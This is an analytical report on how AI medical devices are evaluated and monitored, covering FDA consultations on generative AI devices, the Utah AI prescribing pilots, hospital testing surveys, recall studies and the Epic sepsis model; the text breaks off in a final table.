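There is little evidence yet on what the registry achieves. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully live, with dozens more joining. The College has since published the registry's technical design, but apparently not how the monitored tools perform, how often the registry has detected drift, or whether any hospital has changed anything as a result.

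### What the FDA asked and what it heard

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that manufacturers test many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. The FDA asked what people measure, where they get the data, what prompts them to investigate further and how they respond when performance declines. It was particularly interested in methods already working at scale in clinical settings. It stressed that it was not proposing a policy change.

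More than 100 comments arrived, according to MedTech Dive, and they divided largely by who would have to do the work.

| Who replied | Main position |
|---|---|
| Device makers' associations | Use the existing quality-system rules, with extra monitoring only where risk justifies it |
| Hospitals and surgeons | Make manufacturers responsible |
| Radiology societies | Combine automated monitoring, comparison between sites and expert review |
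| Patients' advocates | Monitor openly, and count the burdens that patients experience |

**Manufacturers.** RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed the clauses of ISO 13485 that already cover feedback, complaints, faulty products and improvement. These clauses show that manufacturers have duties after sale, but the standard does not oblige hospitals to send diagnoses back to them.

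The association also suggested that locked models, which do not change by themselves, may not need monitoring after sale. Kopanitsa's four unaltered systems declined, which is evidence against this.

**Hospitals.** AHA wants the FDA to set monitoring standards for vendors, with measures of performance, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to tell users the results. Depending on risk, a manufacturer might retest its product periodically or monitor it continuously. AHA adds that many rural and other safety-net hospitals have not deployed AI tools because they lack the staff and resources to oversee them. The American College of Surgeons likewise wanted vendors to monitor these tools.

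This division of labour is better for statistics and engineering, but a manufacturer cannot monitor a system alone. The radiologists' society RSNA (2025) advises investigators to look first for causes outside the model, such as a new scanner that labels its images differently or a temporary doctor who uses the software wrongly. It considers these far more common than true drift. The manufacturer would not know about either unless the hospital told it.

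The American College of Radiology asked the FDA to count participation in a registry like its own towards a manufacturer's surveillance commitments. This would give companies a reason to support pooled monitoring. However, the College runs the registry and charges for it, and hospitals would pay fees and supply data to help manufacturers meet their obligations. If the FDA agrees, manufacturers should probably pay much of the cost.

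**Patients.** Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote that people experience a device's mistakes as extra visits, extra tests, confusion and distress. None of the methods above would record these. Another respondent, Dan Noyes, wanted patients to know when a model that affects their care has changed.

The FDA has not chosen between these positions, but it has started to pay for evidence. On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026), a patient safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive said in November that it was looking for hospitals to help develop the method, but he gave no timetable or budget. He also urged hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to take a tool out of use.

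### What evidence would settle it

The replies to the FDA mostly explain who could do the monitoring or who should pay for it. Choosing between the options requires comparing how quickly each finds a real fault, how many false alarms it raises and how much staff time it takes.

Researchers could run that comparison without endangering patients by silently running a second copy of a tool in a network of 60 hospitals that already use it. They would randomly assign each hospital to monitoring by the manufacturer, its own staff or a registry, and give all three groups of monitors the same access to diagnoses. On a date known only to the researchers, they would replace the copy with a weakened version, at every hospital in some rounds and on a single make of scanner in others. A separate drill would test how long each hospital takes to switch off the live tool after an alarm. The silent copy could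 not show how staff respond to alerts, so the researchers would have to study that on tools in live use.

If the registry or the manufacturer found the shared faults months earlier, the law should concentrate on making hospitals supply diagnoses and leave the analysis to whichever did it better. If only local staff found the scanner faults in time, hospitals would still need a duty to monitor, however much central monitoring there was, and small hospitals would need money and help to carry it out. If nobody found the faults soon enough, regulators would have good reason to limit how far hospitals may rely on such tools without a human check.

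## Whether generative AI can be assured for a fixed intended use

Monitoring the X-ray tool may be slow, but its output can be checked, because the tool gives each image one score and a later diagnosis shows whether that score was right. Device rules suit products like this because a regulator can test them for a stated purpose against known answers. The rules suit generative AI less well because it produces text or other content in response to almost any request.

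Suppose the X-ray company adds a chatbot whose stated purpose is to explain radiologists' reports to patients in plain language. A patient asks what a nodule is, then whether it could be cancer, and finally whether to skip the follow-up scan. A wrong answer to the last question could delay a diagnosis. The company can instruct the chatbot not to give such advice, but it then has to show that the instruction works regardless of how the patient words the question or how long the conversation lasts.

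Testing can't cover every conversation a patient might have with a clinical chatbot. Twenty symptoms, each present or absent, give more than a million combinations, before counting differences in wording. The chatbot may also answer the same question differently each time. If 99.5% of its replies are safe and its errors are independent, about one in 20 ten-reply conversations will include an unsafe reply.

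The device maker may not control the model either. Many products use a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another developer has trained and keeps updating. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the device maker may not be able to see how the developer trained the model, what its limitations are or when it changes.

There are few regulatory precedents. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices but apparently no generative ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. However, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, cites UpDoc, a product that uses a language model and was cleared by the FDA in December 2025. The two accounts may differ only over what counts as a generative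 device, because UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol makes the decisions. That design keeps the intended use narrow, but the model can still misinterpret what a patient says and pass the wrong information to the protocol.

### The FDA's two axes

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA's web page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is not guidance, even in draft, and does not address whether the FDA already has the legal powers it would need. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could be months or years away.

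The FDA is considering a grid for judging risk, and one axis is how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes the four positions on that axis.

| Position | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | A score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke |
| Gives information that directs action | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
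| Takes action under a professional's supervision | Starting a set of clinical orders that a doctor oversees |
| Takes action by itself | Prescribing a drug without a doctor |

The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advising a patient with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, although the software only gives information in both cases. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with the same supervision.

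The FDA would judge an output by what it does, regardless of how the company labels it. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. The agency is also considering whether to treat tools for patients as riskier, because patients may be less able to spot an error. For tools that decide who needs urgent care, it would count both missed urgent cases and unnecessary referrals as errors, since sending everyone to hospital wastes resources and eventually leads people to ignore the advice.

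### Three products on the grid

The FDA has not placed the three products below on its grid, so their positions are a judgment based on the FDA's examples. The products are software that drafts the conclusion of an X-ray report; Dora, the telephone assistant that calls patients after cataract surgery; and an AI from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments in a pilot in Utah.

| Product | How independently it acts | Harm from a wrong output |
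|---|---|---|
| X-ray report drafter | Gives information, which directs action if the draft recommends a scan | Severe, if the radiologist accepts a draft that omits a cancer |
| Dora | Acts under supervision if a clinician reviews each call, or by itself if the hospital relies on its decision alone | Serious, since an untreated eye infection can cause blindness |
| Nolla's acne prescriber | Acts under supervision at first, then by itself | Usually limited, such as irritated skin or an ineffective treatment |

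The hospital or the state decides how closely a clinician supervises Dora and the acne prescriber, so supervision can change without any change to the software. An intended use for products like these would therefore have to state the level of supervision as well as the task.

Covington points out that the grid also does not show whether a function is a device, how much evidence each part requires, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes. A company could agree with the FDA about where its product falls on the grid and still not know whether it needs a clinical trial.

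### An examination before sale

The FDA is considering an approach to generative AI that it calls competency-based. It resembles the licensing of doctors, who are not tested on every case they might meet. A company would first test its finished product on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases, and then confirm the results in clinical conditions. Testing the foundation model alone would not be enough.

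Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarks could cover:

- **Safety:** recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, and admitting uncertainty.
- **Clinical proficiency:** medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as drug doses, and communication.
- **Generalizability:** consistent answers when testers repeat or reword a question, and performance across different groups of patients.
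- **Agentic competence:** planning and carrying out several steps safely, for systems that do so.

For the X-ray company's chatbot, testers might try over many turns to get it to say that the patient can skip the scan. They would also mark it down if it refused to explain what a nodule is.

For clinical confirmation, the company might use past patients' questions, a silent trial, actors playing patients, clinicians' judgments of real cases, or a prospective study, though the FDA does not expect every device to need one. Where no single answer is correct, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or a median clinician. Digital Health Insights objects that it is unclear how this comparison would fit with legal liability, or whether it would satisfy patients who doubt the tool's safety.

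The comparison with doctors has a more basic weakness. Examiners can rely on a sample of a doctor's knowledge because they have long experience of how people who pass go on to practise. A language model might answer a hard question correctly because it appeared in the training data, then fail an easier one with unusual wording. The FDA recognises that test questions can leak into training data, and some of its proposed benchmarks would vary the wording. But nobody yet has comparable experience of how well a model's exam results predict its performance with patients.

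The company also needs a pass mark. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) notes that the FDA does not discuss how makers of generative devices should set the design requirements from which acceptance criteria follow, and suggests that this question should come first. The X-ray company could reasonably set a minimum sensitivity for its triage tool. For the chatbot, it would have to decide which answers count as unsafe and how many of them are acceptable.

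### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. A company could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency also asks how to divide this work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies.

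Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one population, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in easier authorisation, but the argument has some force for a product that changes often. Lenz is more doubtful that the FDA would agree to it. The agency allowed for a similar trade in earlier guidance when questions remained about a device's effectiveness, but in her experience it has been reluctant to make one.

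Whether the trade is safe depends on how quickly monitoring would find a serious error. Suppose the chatbot has 50,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000, so that about 50 patients a month receive it. If clinicians review a random 200 conversations each month, they have only about an 18% chance of seeing a dangerous one. The trade is reasonable for advice on poison ivy, but much less so for advice on chest pain.

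Rerunning benchmarks is a better way to detect changes in the foundation model, because the device maker already knows the correct answers. Innolitics suggests running them every night. A sudden fall in the score would reveal an unannounced update, but only if the update affected something the benchmark tests. A predetermined change control plan could cover some updates, but the device maker would struggle to describe another company's future changes in advance.

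The FDA suggests that foundation model developers could give reviewers more information by voluntarily filing confidential details of a model's training, known failures and update commitments. Device makers could then refer to the file in their submissions without seeing its contents. The filing would not authorise the model for any medical use. The FDA recognises that developers have little incentive to disclose these details. Device makers should therefore probably also negotiate contracts that require notice of updates and let them keep using an older version while they test the new one.

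### Doctors, businesses and patients

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. In a separate statement, it distinguished AI as a tool that supports care from the practice of medicine. Taking this together with its liability framework, the AMA is in effect arguing that doctors should stay in charge without being held responsible for every fault in the software. That position is hard to reconcile with the fully autonomous end of the FDA's grid, where no doctor is in charge of the individual decision.

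The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and foundation model companies, also supports a risk-based approach and the idea of two axes. But it wants the FDA to use the grid to decide how much evidence a product needs, not to create new device classes. It asks for objective criteria, with worked examples, and for requirements that rise gradually.

If changing "people with these symptoms often seek care" to "seek care today" required much more evidence, a company might choose the vaguer wording, which could be worse for a patient in danger. Requirements that increase gradually would help to prevent this. The Chamber also objects to the word "competency" because it could imply that software has a general, human-like ability, and it prefers tests of the specific tasks in the intended use. The AMA and the Chamber therefore both have reasons to resist treating an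 AI as a kind of doctor, the AMA to defend a profession and the Chamber to get narrower tests.

The Chamber is less convincing about patients. It says the FDA should not presume a tool is riskier just because patients use it, and gives the example of information to discuss at a future appointment. That distinction is fair if the appointment takes place, but a patient who is wrongly reassured by the chatbot may cancel, and then no professional checks the answer.

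Patients have a different concern: whether they will know that AI is involved. At an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the patient advocate Grace Cordovano cited a survey in which about 91% of patients wanted to know if AI was used in decisions or communications about their care, MedTech Dive reported. She wanted the FDA to recognise patients as end users and give them a structured way to report their experience. Her proposal would also improve monitoring, since a clinician reading a transcript can't always tell that the software misinterpreted the patient.

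In the post *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, Ruttenberg (2026), a neuroscientist and autism advocate, objects that the discussion paper does not mention neurodivergent users. The proposed benchmarks do cover accents, dialects and literacy. A company could add autistic users to those tests but may not think to unless the FDA names them.

### Notes that no device regulator checks

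Whether the MHRA treats ambient voice technology, the software that listens to consultations, as a medical device also depends on its intended use. According to HTN, products that only transcribe, summarise or draft for a clinician to review fall outside device law, and the MHRA advises their users to consider carefully what they need for safe deployment.

There is a good case for this line. The clinician took part in the conversation and can correct the note, and full device regulation would be excessive for software that works much like a typist. But writing a summary means choosing what matters, and a mistake can affect care even if the software never suggests a diagnosis. If the draft omits a penicillin allergy and the clinician doesn't notice, the next doctor may prescribe penicillin.

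Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, measured how often such errors occur in drafts. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in notes that language models had written from consultations and found that 1.47% contained invented information. If uncorrected, 44% of those errors could have affected the patient's diagnosis or treatment. At that rate, a clinician who signs 20 notes of 30 sentences each would have to catch about nine invented statements, four of them potentially serious. The study tested experimental set-ups, several of its researchers worked for a company that makes this software, and newer models may well do better. Still, it shows how much the MHRA's line depends on careful review, which takes up some of the time the software is supposed to save.

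A hospital could find out how well its own review works by comparing a random sample of signed notes with recordings of the consultations, provided patients agree. If serious errors often remained after signing, the MHRA would have a reason to reconsider the exemption for summaries, even if it kept the one for plain transcription.

### The World Health Organization's approach

The World Health Organization's guidance on large multimodal models, published in January 2024, covers models that can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images. It contains more than 40 recommendations and deals with clinical care, use by patients, clerical work, education and research. It therefore includes uses, such as note-taking, that medical device law may not cover.

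The guidance still recommends that developers design models for well-defined tasks, with the accuracy and reliability those tasks need. It also asks governments to assign a regulator to assess and approve models for health care, and to require independent audits after release when organisations use a model on a large scale. The auditors would publish results broken down by users' characteristics, such as age, race or disability.

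The guidance differs from the FDA's approach mainly by giving responsibilities to the foundation model's developer, as well as to the company that builds a product on it and the hospital that uses the product. This is sensible, because only the developer can explain an unexpected change in the model. But the guidance is not binding, and it does not specify how accurate a model should be or how many conversations an auditor should check.

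### Utah's pilots

Utah has gone further than the FDA's discussion paper by letting AI prescribe to patients. One pilot allows an AI from Doctronic to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Under the plan announced in January 2026, physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI worked alone.

Nolla's pilot began on 5 October 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the AI can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Supervision loosens in steps, much as it would under the staged authorisation the UK is exploring. The table uses a 95% confidence limit to show how little a perfect record would prove.

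| Patients | Physician's role | If the physician finds no serious errors, the true rate could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription first | Up to 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | Up to 0.6%, counting all 500 patients |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Dependent on the size of the sample |

An error rate of up to 0.6% may be acceptable for acne creams, since most mistakes would do little lasting harm, but not for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. After Doctronic's 250 renewals, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, and using the same number of renewals for every drug class ignores that some drugs are much more dangerous than others. Showing that serious errors affect fewer than one patient in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients with no serious errors. An expert quoted by Medical Economics puts medication renewal among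 the higher-risk uses, for which clinicians should examine performance critically instead of trusting the vendor.

The weekly sample would be slow to reveal a rare problem. If a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and one in 500 has a serious error, the physician would need about four months to have an even chance of seeing one.

### How to test the thresholds

The most direct test would check whether results from the first 500 patients predict results for later ones. After the 500th patient, dermatologists could assess a random sample of 1,000 new patients without seeing the AI's choices, and compare their decisions with its prescriptions. If they found serious errors at a rate well above the agreed limit, Utah would know that it had loosened supervision too early. The state and the company would need to agree on the limit, and on what counts as a serious error, before looking at the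 results.

Utah also needs to know how often the reviewing physicians catch errors. The organisers could add some deliberately wrong prescriptions to the physicians' queue, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching a pharmacy. If physicians caught only 70% of these, finding no errors in 500 patients would be compatible with a true error rate of up to nearly 0.9%, instead of 0.6%.

Even a perfect reviewer can miss a problem that the AI's questions did not uncover, such as a pregnancy the patient did not mention. The pilot should therefore include a follow-up with patients after about three months to ask about side effects, whether their skin improved and whether another clinician changed the diagnosis. Asking the same questions of patients who used an ordinary online doctor would show whether the AI does worse than the care it replaces.

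The results would apply only to the version of the AI that produced them. If Nolla changed the underlying model after the 500th patient, physicians would need to resume approving prescriptions until the new version's results justified stopping again.

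## Whether following the guidance makes care safer

The pilots in Utah could show whether one AI prescribes safely. They could not show whether the documents on assurance make care safer, and nobody appears to have tested that by comparing hospitals that follow the guidance with similar hospitals that do not. The evidence that exists bears on four narrower questions:

- Do companies, researchers and hospitals do what the documents ask?
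- Do they behave differently because of the documents?
- Does the recommended work catch faults?
- Do patients do better as a result?

A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the next. For example, a hospital could test its X-ray tool every year to satisfy an accreditor but never act on the results.

### Public evidence on authorised devices

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the FDA's public information on all 903 AI devices it had listed by August 2024. They found a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%). For 218 (24%), the summary stated that there had been no such study, and for 180 (20%) it did not say whether there had been one.

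Even when a device had been studied, the public summary often gave little detail. Only 12 of the 505 devices had a randomised trial, and for 259 the summary did not give the study's design. Sensitivity was available for 36%, results by sex for 29% and results by age for 23%. A hospital comparing X-ray tools could therefore struggle to find the figures it needs most.

Evidence missing from the public record may still exist, because the FDA sees a confidential file that may contain much more. Confidentiality is a less convincing explanation for the 218 devices with no clinical study, but their makers had not necessarily broken any rule. About 97% of the 903 devices took the 510(k) route, which does not always require clinical testing. The audit ended before the FDA issued its 2025 draft guidance, which asks for fuller public summaries. It therefore can't show whether the draft works, but later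 researchers can use it as a baseline.

### Recalls

Two studies have examined whether manufacturers are more likely to recall AI devices that lack clinical evidence. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices to its recall database. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) modelled the time from authorisation to recall and added reports of faults from the United States and 18 European countries.

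| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Main comparison | Devices with no reported validation against the rest | Devices whose summaries do not mention a clinical study against those with one |
| Adjusted result | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | Rate of recall 1.39 times as high (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52) |
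| Adjusted for whether the device includes hardware | No | Yes |

The last row may explain much of the difference. In the data that Ren and colleagues used, manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. A scanner's recall for a faulty part is weak evidence about its AI. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 7.8% for devices with no clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one. After adjustment, the estimated one-year risk of recall for a typical combined device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped heavily.

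Ren and colleagues still describe missing information as a risk factor because they accept any effect that their model gives at least an 80% probability, a looser standard than most medical studies use. The two teams also used almost the same list of devices, so their agreement on the direction of the effect is not independent confirmation. A link between weak evidence and recalls is plausible, but probably weaker than the figure of 2.8 suggests.

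Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because, like incident reports, they depend on somebody noticing a fault. They also leave out any fault that a maker corrects in an update without calling it a recall. Lee and colleagues found that stock market-listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The gap may also exist because listed companies have more products in use and better systems for handling complaints.

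The timing and causes of recalls are more useful. Lee and colleagues found that 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices, which is a reason to monitor new tools closely at first. Among the 43 recalled devices in the study by Ren and colleagues, the most commonly reported type of problem was people using the device differently from how its maker expected, which affected 12 devices. Software faults affected 11. Training and local checks might stop people from using a device in unexpected ways, but better accuracy tests before sale would not.

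### Adherence to reporting guidelines

Estimates of how well researchers follow CONSORT-AI seem to vary widely. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, a 2024 review of 65 trials, found that the median trial report met 90% of the guideline, but only 10 of the 65 reports mentioned using it. Most authors may have been reporting these details anyway, so high adherence is not good evidence that the guideline changed their reporting.

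*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) covers 73 trials with 24,150 participants. Only 12% of the trial reports cited CONSORT-AI. 23% fully reported which version of the AI the trial had used, and 36.5% fully reported an analysis of its errors or explained why there was none. None of the 72 applicable reports explained how the researchers had handled poor-quality input.

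Ko and colleagues broke each item into detailed questions and counted it as reported only if a paper's authors had answered all of them, so their percentages can't be compared directly with the 90%. They also argue that some items suit generative AI badly. For example, the guideline has no item for the standing instructions given to a chatbot, although these can change every answer. Some of the poor adherence is therefore due to the guideline itself.

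*Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found average adherence of 34% to reporting checklists across 53 studies of prediction models. Machine learning studies scored 28% against TRIPOD+AI, and studies using conventional statistics scored 38% against the older TRIPOD checklist. Many of the machine learning studies probably appeared before TRIPOD+AI, so they could not have followed it.

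A before-and-after comparison is a better test of whether a guideline changes practice. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (Singh, 2025) compared abstracts on AI in orthopaedics from the 18 months before and the 18 months after TRIPOD+AI.

| Item in the abstract | Before (214 abstracts) | After (308 abstracts) |
|---|---|---|
| How the authors measured performance | 96.7% | 98.4% |
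| Numbers of participants and outcome events | 32.7% | 39.9% |
| Results with confidence intervals | 18.7% | 16.6% |
| Study registration | 0.5% | 1.0% |

None of these changes was statistically significant, and no abstract in either period had all four items. One person did all the scoring, the full papers may have reported more than their abstracts did, and many of the later studies were probably under way before the guideline came out. Even so, the guideline clearly did not transform reporting in this field within 18 months of publication.

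Enforcement may matter more. Singh cites earlier research in which journals improved reporting by making authors submit a completed checklist, but only three of the 52 journals in the 2024 review of CONSORT-AI endorsed or required that guideline.

### What hospitals say they test

The best figures on hospitals come from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of hospitals that used predictive AI, including 1,587 in 2024.

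| Check | At least a few models, 2024 | Most or all models, 2024 | Most or all models, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 63% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 44% |
| Monitoring after installation | 79% | 58% | Not asked |

The Joint Commission guidance can't have caused this encouraging trend, because it came out a year after the 2024 survey. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey and found that 47% of hospitals with predictive models made all three checks on most or all of them. Another 33% made none of the checks on most of their models.

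These answers were self-reported by one person at each hospital, usually in the IT department. About half of the hospitals did not reply, and those with good governance may have been more likely to. When asked about accuracy, 15% did not know whether their hospital had tested its models, and only about 3% reported testing none. A hospital could also report testing its models after comparing a few alerts with patients' notes. A more reliable survey would ask each hospital for its latest test report and have an independent statistician read a random sample of them.

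Less information is available on newer tools. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, but gives no figures on how many had tested it.

### A fault that outside testing found

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known case of a hospital tool that did badly in independent tests. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis.

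The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

Part of the gap came from what each side measured. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explained that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful, though he said its analysis was not wrong. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by recognising cases that staff had already found.

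Several current documents could have exposed these faults, at different stages.

| Document | Stage | What it could have exposed | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 with BS/AAMI 34971 | Model development | Alerts that arrive after treatment has begun, as a hazard | Somebody on the team thinking of it |
| PROBAST+AI | Evaluation | Unsuitable inputs and a poor definition of sepsis | A published study for readers to appraise |
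| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Clearance | A weak reference standard and too little testing at new sites | The FDA reviewing the software as a device |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Deployment | Poor accuracy in the hospital's own patients | The hospital running the test and defining sepsis clinically |

A hazard analysis could have found the problem earliest, but a silent trial at each hospital would have been the most reliable check. Such a trial would have collected cases quickly, because sepsis is far more common among inpatients than lung cancer is among people having chest X-rays. Michigan saw about 240 cases a month, enough to show within one month that the AUROC was between roughly 0.59 and 0.67, well below Epic's figures.

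ISO 14971 is the only document in the table that existed in some form when Epic released the model. The Michigan researchers found the fault by doing the kind of work the later guidance recommends. The case is therefore good evidence for independent local testing, but not for any particular document.

Other outside tests have produced similar results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled outside tests of several Epic tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, and at individual hospitals it ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The models for readmission and end-of-life care also fell short of Epic's figures, but the general deterioration model matched them.

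### What has changed since 2021

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. Hospitals train it on their own records, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

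The new version still needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even with locally chosen thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before they could be reliably scored. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there, not 60%.

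A test that finds a fault protects patients only if somebody has the authority and the will to change or withdraw the tool. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. All four health systems in the new study had used it to trigger alerts until they switched. Michigan apparently switched in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published their results. Hospitals may have had reasons to keep the first version, such as the lack of a ready replacement.

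### Whether patients do better

Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, so it does not show whether the better model saves lives. Large trials of AI tools have sometimes failed to confirm promising early results. Baydili and colleagues describe a single-centre trial in which AI cut the share of stomach tumours that doctors missed during endoscopy from 27.3% to 6.1%. A later trial with 29,514 participants at 24 hospitals found tumours in 1.42% of patients with AI and 1.25% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The procedures also took longer with AI.

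This supports guidance that asks for large trials at several hospitals, because a buyer who relied on the first result would have expected too much of the tool. The support is indirect, since these trials compare care with and without a tool. To find out whether guidance helps, researchers would have to compare hospitals that follow the guidance when they adopt a tool with hospitals that adopt the same tool without following the guidance.

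### The cost of delay

Requirements can also harm patients by keeping a useful tool out of care. The size of that harm is largely unknown. There seems to be no good study of the cost of complying with these documents, or of how many patients have waited for a beneficial AI tool because of them. Most industry respondents to the UK's call for evidence thought the rules too restrictive, but their opinion does not show how large the burden is.

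The closest thing to evidence comes from Everson and colleagues, who compared hospitals' checks on predictive models with their use of generative AI in 2024.

| Checks made on most or all predictive models | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, never or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| All three | 40% | 40% | 20% |

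Hospitals that made all three checks were less likely to be using generative AI already than those that made only one, as we would expect if careful testing slows adoption. But about two-thirds of the thorough hospitals that were not yet using it planned to within a year, and the hospitals that checked least were the slowest of all to adopt it. The survey can't show that testing caused any delay. Large hospital chains often make one decision for all their sites, so a few chains could strongly influence the pattern.

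Overall adoption has been fast. In 2024, 56% of hospitals had generative AI in their health records or planned to within a year, and Richwine and colleagues found that 61% had it in 2025. The most common use was drafting notes from consultations, and software for this is often not regulated as a medical device. These figures are therefore weak evidence of whether the FDA or a notified body delays diagnostic tools.

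Whether a test is worth the delay depends mostly on how long it takes. Suppose a new sepsis tool is equally likely to prevent ten deaths a year at a hospital or to cause four by distracting staff. Without a test, the hospital would need three years to notice the harm, so a reliable test would save six lives on average. Waiting for the results would lose an average of 1.25 lives if the test took three months, and ten if it took two years. Delay is therefore a strong argument against slow requirements, but a weak one against a short silent trial.

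### A trial of the guidance itself

A trial of reporting guidelines would be fairly cheap. Journals could randomly choose which authors must submit a completed checklist, and reviewers who did not know which authors had been chosen could score the published papers.

Researchers could test whether guidance protects patients by recruiting hospitals that still use the first Epic sepsis model and want to replace it. Half, chosen at random, would get money and staff to follow the Joint Commission guidance in full. They would run a silent trial, choose the threshold locally, monitor the tool monthly and name a person who can switch it off. The other hospitals would replace the model in their usual way and get the same help later.

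An outside team would measure each of the four questions separately:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Do hospitals follow the guidance? | Auditors inspect test reports and monitoring records |
| Does it change what they do? | How many hospitals alter the threshold, delay the launch or reject the tool |
| Does it catch faults? | How many of the faults found by the outside team each hospital also finds, and how soon |
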